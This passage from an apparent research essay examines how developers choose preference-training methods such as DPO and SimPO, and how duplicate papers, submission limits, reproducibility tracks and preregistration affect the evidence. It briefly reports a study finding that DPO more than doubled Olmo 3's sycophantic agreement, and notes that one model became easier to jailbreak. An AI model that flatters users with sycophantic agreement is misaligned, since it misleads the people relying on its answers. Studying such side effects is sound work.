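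Other choices made as much difference as the loss. Ai2's own mixture of preference pairs beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 points on the 70B. When the team lowered the 70B model's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, its score rose by 3.2 points with the final data but fell by 1.6 points with an earlier mixture, so a setting copied from a paper could easily be wrong for a developer's own data.

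### A better-tuned test of SimPO

Two attempts are too few to judge SimPO fairly. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-following version of Tülu 3 8B and searched 32 combinations of data size, learning rate, β and margin. DPO raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4.

Most of SimPO's one-point deficit comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4% and DPO scored 36.1%. Across the other ten benchmarks, SimPO trailed by an average of 0.3 points and scored higher on four. Meng and colleagues had reported SimPO's main gains on AlpacaEval 2 and one other test.

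The opposite pattern appears in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which promotes a rival variant and reports that a released SimPO model did best on AlpacaEval 2 but much worse on other benchmarks. A developer could therefore reject SimPO because of its AlpacaEval 2 score in one setup and because of its scores on other benchmarks in another.

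Geng and colleagues note that their result agrees with Ai2's earlier one, but the two results are not independent. Hamish Ivison worked on both projects, which started from versions of Tülu 3 and used a similar set of benchmarks. The training data and the amount of tuning differed, so the agreement still adds some support.

The comparison with SimPO was a side experiment in a study of whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the preferred answer is mediocre. For each prompt, the team took the preferred answer from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Tülu 3's original preference data relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, yet DPO scored 63.0 with those data and 63.4 with the Qwen pairs.

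The results depended considerably on which models wrote the answers. The three cheap data sets gave averages between 59.3 and 63.4, a range about four times the gap between DPO and SimPO. The model trained on the best of the three was less safe, which the 11 benchmarks didn't show. It averaged 85.5 on six safety tests, compared with 87.3 for the model trained on the original data and 93.2 for the starting model. It was particularly easy to jailbreak, that is, to get around its safety training with prompts designed for that purpose.

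### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Ai2 used the idea in its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with DPO on 200,000 pairs, with preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In an initial test, training a 7B model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using them in DPO raised it to 72.9.

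The team also compared DPO with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or another model scores the answers. From a starting score of 70.1, DPO reached 72.7, reinforcement learning reached 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning reached 74.1. Ai2 adopted the combination. Each score comes from one run, so the 0.8-point gap is weak evidence that DPO alone beats reinforcement learning alone, but the combination also did better in the team's more detailed plots.

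These comparisons vary the data and the order of training, and all use DPO as the preference method. The team did search over learning rates and amounts of data. For reinforcement learning, it wrote that long, expensive runs had kept it from testing the full range of data sets and algorithms, and it tried new algorithmic changes mainly on maths.

Ai2 adopted incremental work for reinforcement learning, after at least some testing of its own. It started from GRPO, which scores several answers to one prompt and rewards those above the group's average, and added small changes from other papers, including DAPO and Dr GRPO. Ai2 dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, citing common practice, and reported that this did no harm. It also tried a change called overlong filtering but found no consistent benefit.

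Hugging Face compared loss functions more directly while building SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. According to the company's *Smol Training Playbook*, the team trained on instruction-following prompts from Tülu 3, then tested the models on IFEval and other skills. It chose APO-zero, a variant of DPO that raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. APO-zero improved the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points and had the best overall results on the other tests. That gain is measured against the model before preference training, so it doesn't show how much better APO-zero was than DPO.

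The team also tested β between 0.01 and 0.99 and found that 0.1, the library's default, worked best. The playbook says that a higher β lets a model follow the preference data more closely, but the library's documentation agrees with the standard theory that a higher β keeps the model nearer its starting point. Kruzhilov's finding that β also changes the size of the training updates might explain why the team saw the reverse. A small team that reads only one of these pages could adjust β in the wrong direction.

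*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) points out that SmolLM3's preference data resemble Olmo 3's. Both developers used some of Tülu 3's prompts and generated answers with the same two Qwen3 models, and the Olmo 3 team knew about SmolLM3. Laboratories could mistake the resemblance for two developers independently confirming the same method.

A later study, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that this kind of data may work less well on smaller models. Five data sets, each built from one pair of models, raised the average score of a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters by only 0.55 points. The preference mixture that Ai2 had built for a small Olmo 2 model raised the Qwen2 model's score by 3.2 points.

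Developers haven't settled on an order for the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several open models, and DPO comes before reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 but after it for the newer Apertus 1.5. Geng and Lambert note that researchers usually study preference training on its own, although in practice the stages interact. They found that a model that scored lower than another before DPO could score much higher after it. Testing another DPO variant on the usual Llama model would do little to help a developer with this problem.

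### How much protection do in-house tests give?

The strongest evidence that in-house tests protect developers is Ai2's experience with SimPO. The published gains put SimPO on the shortlist, but it did worse in Ai2's own setup, and Ai2 wasted two training runs on it. Even a wrong choice between well-tuned loss functions would probably have done little harm, since the difference is often only a point or two. Ai2 and Hugging Face also talked to their models before choosing a version, which can reveal problems that a benchmark misses.

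But in-house tests can miss the same problems as the published ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Preference pairs built from a large and a small model raised the rate more than pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

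Ai2's main benchmarks for Olmo 3 cover areas such as maths, coding, knowledge, chat and safety, but include no separate score for sycophancy. They include AlpacaEval 2, the test that researchers use to promote DPO variants. Ai2's own tests had confirmed that the new data improved the benchmark scores, and outside researchers reported the side effect months later. Duplicate papers didn't cause this problem, but it shows how a careful developer can choose a method with a serious flaw when its tests don't measure the relevant behaviour.

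Laboratories also can't use in-house tests to find a good method that isn't on their shortlist. Hugging Face left reinforcement learning out of SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time and because the model was already doing well. After the release, the team tried GRPO on the model's non-reasoning mode and got nearly twice the score on a maths competition benchmark that they had got with APO. The team might have decided differently if they had tested GRPO earlier, but misleading papers aren't among the reasons given in the playbook.

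Small teams have less protection against being misled. A DPO run for the 8B Tülu 3 model took 10 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. If the time is proportional to the number of preference pairs, a 32-run search like the one for SimPO would take about 1,400 processor-hours. A university group without that much computing time has to rely on published settings or library defaults. Li's tests took far less computing time, but most of them used a much smaller model, and the ranking changed at a larger size.

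Some groups copy a developer's whole recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an academic study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, follows Olmo 3's imitation training and DPO stages, with 150,000 preference pairs. This is sensible because it lets the researchers concentrate on their own question. But they may also copy side effects such as the increase in sycophancy, which nobody had reported when the study came out.

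Handbooks can have a similar influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that most open training frameworks now use GRPO as their default reinforcement-learning algorithm. If a newcomer chooses GRPO for that reason and publishes a paper using it, the next reader may see that paper as further support for GRPO.

Outside assessors, such as regulators and auditors, probably depend on the literature most, because they usually can't retrain a company's model to check whether it chose a sound method. If ten papers based on one experimental setup recommend a variant of DPO, an assessor might wrongly criticise a company for using ordinary DPO.

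The evidence from Ai2 and Hugging Face suggests that in-house tests protect developers with enough computing power from being misled when they choose between loss functions, but it is less reassuring about what those tests measure. There is too little information to judge whether companies with closed models are protected too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* compares several kinds of training data in detail, but it doesn't show how the company chose its algorithms. Closed laboratories might have tested every promising variant or relied on the same papers as everyone else.

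### What evidence would show a wrong choice?

To trace a wrong choice to the literature, researchers would need a record from the time of the decision showing which papers the team read, which methods it considered and why it rejected the others. A later explanation would be less reliable, because people tend to remember the reasons that fit the outcome. The researchers would also have to show that the papers were misleading, for example because five of the eight that favoured the chosen method reported the same experiment.

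Anyone claiming that these practices misled a developer would also need to show that its choice was wrong. To test whether the rejected method was better, the developer, or someone with access to its model and data, could train the model several times with each method, using the same tuning budget for both, and score the results on prompts that neither team had used before. Even if the rejected method was better, the developer might have made the same choice after reading an accurate literature, perhaps because the chosen method was cheaper.

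An experiment on readers could test that last point directly. Researchers could give 200 machine-learning engineers the same findings about DPO variants, with every paper listed separately for half of them and the papers grouped by experiment and setup for the other half. Each engineer would then choose three methods to test. If 50% of engineers with the separate list and 30% of those with the grouped list would choose a heavily published variant, an experiment of this size would detect the difference a little over 80% of the time.

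If the developers of the TRL library changed its default loss or β, researchers could also compare the settings used in models released before and after the change. A sudden shift among small teams, with little change among large developers, would suggest that small teams mostly accept the defaults while large developers choose their own settings.

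## When does publishing in small pieces help, and which rules reduce the harm?

Fewer papers wouldn't necessarily mean better evidence. Researchers can use a short paper to warn other teams about a fault in shared data, or to report that a published method failed on another model. A limit that stops duplicates may stop those papers too. arXiv and the machine-learning conferences introduced several limits in 2025 and 2026, but most restrict how much people submit, and few help readers tell whether two papers report the same experiment.

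### The case for small, early papers

Developers replace their models so often that a slow study may describe a model few people still use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 six months later. A team that studied Opus 4 for three months and then waited three more for a conference's decision would have published any warning about the model too late for most users.

Early release also lets other teams check a result sooner. Other teams had already reproduced emergent misalignment with new training data by the time *Nature* published its version of the study.

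The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invite work at any stage, so at least part of the field already favours early release. Avasthi (2026) makes the most explicit recent argument for it, though about open science, not alignment. Avasthi considers the paper an arbitrary unit inherited from print journals, and argues that a single figure with its data, a small change to a method or an analysis that led nowhere could save another laboratory months of work.

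The argument for publishing in small pieces is strongest for null results. Suppose a new DPO variant has no real advantage, 20 teams try it, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing gain by luck. On average, one team will see such a gain. If only that team publishes, readers will find a single, favourable study. One-page reports from the other 19 teams would correct that impression, although each would look thin on its own.

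Researchers do leave such results unpublished. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the inventors of a new optimiser, a procedure for updating a model during training, reported that it beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the inventors had tuned the older optimiser badly, but thought the field wouldn't value a paper about the mistake, so the only record of it is on Twitter.

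A small correction can also affect many papers at once. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An influential OpenAI paper on RLHF gave a formula for how far this moves the model's output from where it started:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers, the formula gives a distance of 1.8. Later researchers used the formula to study how models exploit reward models. But Schaeffer and colleagues explain that it gives only an upper limit. If a model always writes the same answer to a prompt, choosing among 16 copies changes nothing, and the true distance is 0. The error is probably small for long answers, which rarely repeat exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the error affected the original studies. A short paper would be enough to report the result.

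Small projects also help train researchers. NeurIPS's announcement about the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, *MLRC 2026*, describes university courses in which students reproduce published papers. A student can finish such a project in a term and receive clearer credit for it than they would as the seventh author of a large study.

### The cost to reviewers and moderators

Every submission takes up someone else's time. Submissions to arXiv in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris, or more than one for every five papers. Volunteers do most of the moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. Small papers are supposed to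 be justified by the early warnings they provide, but the extra submissions can delay those warnings.

Splitting a study into several conference papers increases the total time spent reviewing it. Suppose each submission needs four reviews, and a reviewer spends five hours on a full paper and three on a short one. The study would take 20 hours to review as one full paper and 36 hours as three short ones. Each of the 12 reviewers might also see only part of the experiment, which makes them less likely to notice that the three papers share one training run.

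ICLR gives the scarcity of qualified reviewers as the main reason for its new limits. Its organisers want reviewers to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it matters, which takes experience that newcomers often lack. When newcomers greatly outnumber experts, there may not be enough qualified people to review every paper. AI tools make this worse because someone who can't check a paper's claims can now produce one that looks finished. The organisers add that policymakers and companies rely on peer review when they can't assess the research themselves.

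These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Forum posts and preprints take up no conference reviewers' time, and forum posts take up no arXiv moderators' time. A team could release each result as soon as it is ready, then submit one complete paper that lists the earlier releases. Other researchers would still get the early warning, reviewers would read only one paper, and careful readers would count all the releases as one study. This works less well for a junior researcher whose employer gives credit only for conference papers.

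### arXiv's restrictions

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for a view or a policy, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that it saw the change mainly as stricter enforcement of an existing rule. Review articles had never been an official content type, and moderators had accepted them at their discretion.

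The rule is well suited to addressing near-identical surveys that make a claim look better supported than it is. The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers are unaffected, so the rule does nothing about duplicate experiments or yet another variant of DPO. It can also move surveys elsewhere without reducing their number. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to deposit the same kinds of paper there and receive a permanent identifier immediately. There appears to be no published count of surveys before and after the change.

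SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, tried a broader restriction. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models and the future of AI, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). It still considered some empirical social research on AI case by case. The pause gave moderators a rest and time to write a policy, but because it excluded papers by topic, it turned away careful studies of new models along with worthless ones.

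arXiv's most general limit began on October 1, 2026. Each person may now submit two new papers per calendar month and have three in progress at once. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools. Gault reports that its complaint covered both "thin papers of narrow scope" and salami papers. It had already tightened its rules twice that year, by requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established one and by announcing one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

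Two papers a month is a loose limit on splitting. It allows 24 papers a year, about ten times the average for computer science authors on arXiv. A researcher who divides one study into three papers can post two in October and the third on November 1. The limit also doesn't apply to coauthors, so a team of four could post eight papers a month by taking turns to submit. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to do this. Avasthi notes that arXiv advises coauthors to coordinate who submits, and that businesses selling papers could coordinate submissions in the same way.

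Submissions still rose by 4.4% in the first month, to the record reported by Times Higher Education. September and October both had 22 weekdays, and growth at the previous year's rate would have produced a rise of about 3.7%, so there is no sign that the limit reduced the total. One month is very little evidence, though, because conference deadlines also affect when people submit. The total is also a poor test of a rule aimed at the heaviest submitters, since 21,076 people submitting two papers each could have produced October's record. It would be more useful to know whether moderators now spend less time on poor papers, or whether the delays have shortened.

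Avasthi objects that the limit affects the wrong people, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters at once. A paper that moderators reject still counts towards the two allowed each month, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to check where results come from, quickly accepting papers linked to their data, code and version histories and holding the others for closer inspection.

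That would help against papers with no real research behind them, but it wouldn't stop splitting, because three papers from one training run would all have genuine data and code. The records would be more useful for showing readers that all three came from the same run.

### Conference quotas

ICLR and AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, both limited submissions for their 2027 meetings. The next table compares their rules.

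| | ICLR 2027 | AISTATS 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any author | 20 papers | 12 papers |
| Limit for newcomers | 1 paper on which no author is qualified to review | 3 papers |
| Who is a newcomer | Someone with no paper at a major conference in AI, machine learning, vision, robotics or language processing | Someone with no paper at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS |

The difference in the second row matters to students. At ICLR, a student can submit several papers if each has a qualified coauthor, but AISTATS sets a limit of three even if every paper has a well-known coauthor. AISTATS also defines experience more narrowly, so someone with ten papers at language-processing conferences still counts as a newcomer. If authors are still over the limit at the deadline, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone is within it. Teams can't choose which papers are kept, so they have a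 strong reason to count each author's submissions beforehand.

ICLR published data to support its newcomer rule. About 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author who was also a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The submissions without a reviewing author were weaker on average, though the organisers describe many as excellent.

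A one-paper limit might remove only a few submissions. About 40% of the papers in this group, or 8% of all submissions, came from teams that submitted more than one such paper. If each of those teams had submitted two, the limit would have removed 4% of all submissions. The organisers expected the group to be much larger in 2027, in which case the limit would have a greater effect.

The limit of 20 papers affects very few people. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews? Stop Asking Nicely and Start Incentivizing with a Credit System*, gives figures for the 2025 conference that show why it may not reduce submissions much:

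| Rank among the most frequent authors | Papers as first author | Papers as last author | Papers in any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 34 | 42 |
| 25th | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| 50th | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 100th | 3 | 8 | 14 |

The first author usually does most of the work, and nobody was first author on more than seven papers. Between 25 and 49 people were on more than 20 papers in any author position. Zhong suspects that such people would respond to a limit by taking their names off some papers, which their colleagues would then submit anyway. The person with 42 papers could meet a limit of 20 by taking their name off 22 of them, and the conference would still receive the same number of papers. Zhong acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of this yet.

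Submission limits can also lead to undeserved authorship, because a newcomer with a second paper needs a qualified coauthor, and a senior researcher could offer to be listed without contributing. ICLR's organisers recognise this risk and are looking for cases. They set the limit of 20 partly to stop anyone from lending their name on a large scale. They accept that the newcomer rule could hurt researchers from other disciplines, and junior researchers who are resubmitting good papers after poor reviews. They avoided a lower general limit because students in large groups often can't decide whether their supervisor is listed as a coauthor.

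A team that splits one study into three papers stays within all of these limits if one author is qualified to review. A stricter limit would probably lead some teams to combine their results into one long paper. The evidence would be no stronger, because the runs, data and judge would be the same. Readers would be less likely to count the study three times, but reviewers might have to search a 60-page appendix for the main comparison.

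Zhong proposes rewards and penalties instead. Researchers would earn points for reviewing and spend them at any participating conference, for example 5 points to decline a review or 100 for free registration. Zhong argues that the number of submissions will stay high as long as authors can resubmit weak papers without penalty. A paper with a one-in-four chance of acceptance at each attempt will need four submissions on average, and separate limits at each conference do little to reduce that number. No conference seems to have tried the points system.

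The results of the quotas aren't known either, because neither conference had announced its decisions by early December 2026. ICLR's organisers plan to share data on the outcome.

### Rewarding people who check results

Other proposals would make papers easier to correct or connect without changing how many are published. Schaeffer and colleagues want the large conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, with its own reviewing standards. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link each critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

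They argue that critics currently have few good options. Conferences can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper, and reviewers are often indifferent to a critique of work they don't know. A paper in the online journal *Distill* challenged a well-known result on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. It has only 2% as many citations as the original paper. In another of their cases, Francesco Orabona says the main contribution of a paper that won an award at ICML in 2023 had been established eight years earlier.

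Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is anecdotal. Orabona co-wrote the paper, and several of the other co-authors wrote critiques that it cites. Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a case that counts against their side. Researchers who had criticised a defence against adversarial attacks later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims, so critiques need checking as much as the papers they criticise.

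The proposed track would also exclude many of the small papers that alignment researchers need, because its reviewers would favour critiques of influential work that change widely held beliefs. A report that one obscure DPO variant failed on a second model would probably not qualify, although a reader deciding whether to use that variant would want to see it.

Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal at NeurIPS in 2025. Its closest equivalent is the reproducibility track that NeurIPS introduced in 2026, which grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The challenge began in 2018 by inviting people to try to reproduce a paper of their choice. The track accepts failed and partial reproductions, tests of old results in new settings, and studies of whole groups of related papers. A reanalysis of DPO variants on several base models would fit well.

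Authors must first publish in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so critiques get a full journal review, but the track is slow for urgent warnings. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for the first year, with presentations planned for December 10. The NeurIPS main conference had 21,575 valid submissions the year before, according to Zhong. The track gives some researchers credit for checking others' work, but at its present size it can cover only a tiny part of the literature.

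### Public logs of experiments

AI agents can check far more papers. *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a challenge that Hugging Face ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, to reproduce papers accepted at ICML. Participants had a coding agent try to reproduce a paper, then published a logbook of the experiments, including simplifications and failures. The instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to identify the paper's claims first and keep the log as they worked.

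The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports these results from an automated judge:

| Result | Share of the papers examined |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All examined claims reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% (242 papers) |

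One confirmed fault was a mismatch between the loss function in a paper and the one in its code, an error that could easily mislead someone comparing DPO variants. The 23% figure isn't an error rate for ICML papers. Some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, and many tests were inconclusive because the original authors hadn't released enough material or because the participants could run only a small version of the experiment. Given the conflicts between teams, one failed reproduction by an agent shouldn't settle a question either.

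These logs recorded other people's attempts to repeat the work. If the original authors published their own logs, readers could see how many settings the team had tried before reporting its best score. Readers could also recognise when two papers used the same training run. Authors could still leave out runs, so a complete log would depend partly on software that records every run automatically.

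### Linking papers and updating surveys

Linking versions of a paper is probably the easiest way to reduce double-counting. arXiv already has some of the necessary rules. *Policies for specific content types* allows authors to post new work as another version of an existing paper, with a note explaining the main differences. All versions then share one identifier. New versions don't count toward the limit of two papers a month, so authors have a small incentive to update an old paper instead of posting a second one.

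arXiv usually refuses very short work, but the same policy allows short comments on existing papers, which don't have to stand on their own. A comment must include the original paper's identifier in its title or comments line, and the original authors may post a reply under the same rule. A two-page report that a DPO variant failed on another base model could qualify if the moderators found it interesting enough.

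These rules don't require authors to link a workshop paper to the conference paper that repeats its experiment. Voluntary links probably won't be enough, since Mariani and colleagues found that speech and language researchers often reused text without citing its source.

A stronger rule would give every substantial experiment a permanent identifier, like the registration number of a medical trial, and require authors to include it in every paper, post and system card that reports the experiment. Readers of the Google Research team's ranking of RLHF algorithms could then see how many of its 3,500 runs were new. Conferences would have to hide the identifier from reviewers until after the decision, since it could reveal the authors' names. The benefits for alignment research are untested.

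A continuously updated survey could likewise replace several competing ones. Medical researchers already maintain "living" reviews, adding new studies as they appear. arXiv's version system could support this even when the team changes, because it allows a cover page showing who wrote which part. The main obstacle may be credit, since a person who adds 30 studies to someone else's survey gets less recognition than the author of a new one. Relying on a single survey is also risky, because its readers will repeat its mistakes.

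### Registering plans and sharing a tuning budget

Preregistration means publishing a plan before seeing the results. A team testing a new DPO variant would list the base models, data, benchmarks and range of settings, and the comparison they would use to judge whether the variant had succeeded. They could still explore other ideas, but readers would know which results came from the plan. A register of these plans would also reveal studies that never led to a paper, including the 19 failures in the earlier example.

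Preregistration would be easier to evade in alignment research than in medicine. Recruiting patients for a clinical trial takes months or years, so the organisers can't easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. A small DPO run takes a few hours, so a team could try ten variants privately and then register a plan to test the best one. Preregistration would be more convincing if someone else held the final test prompts and released them only after the team had submitted its model.

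A shared tuning budget addresses the extra effort that inventors put into tuning their own methods. If a team tries 20 settings for its variant and 20 for DPO, picking the best score inflates both results by a similar amount, so most of the inflation cancels out in the comparison. Spangher and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues already compared methods in roughly this way, and most variants showed little or no advantage over DPO.

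Teams would still have to agree on what equal effort means. If they try six values for each setting, a full search takes six runs for a method with one setting and 36 for a method with two. A budget of six runs would favour the simpler method, while a budget of 36 would let teams search its single setting in much finer steps. Publishing each method's best score after 6, 12 and 36 runs would show whether a variant scores higher when well tuned or is just easier to tune.
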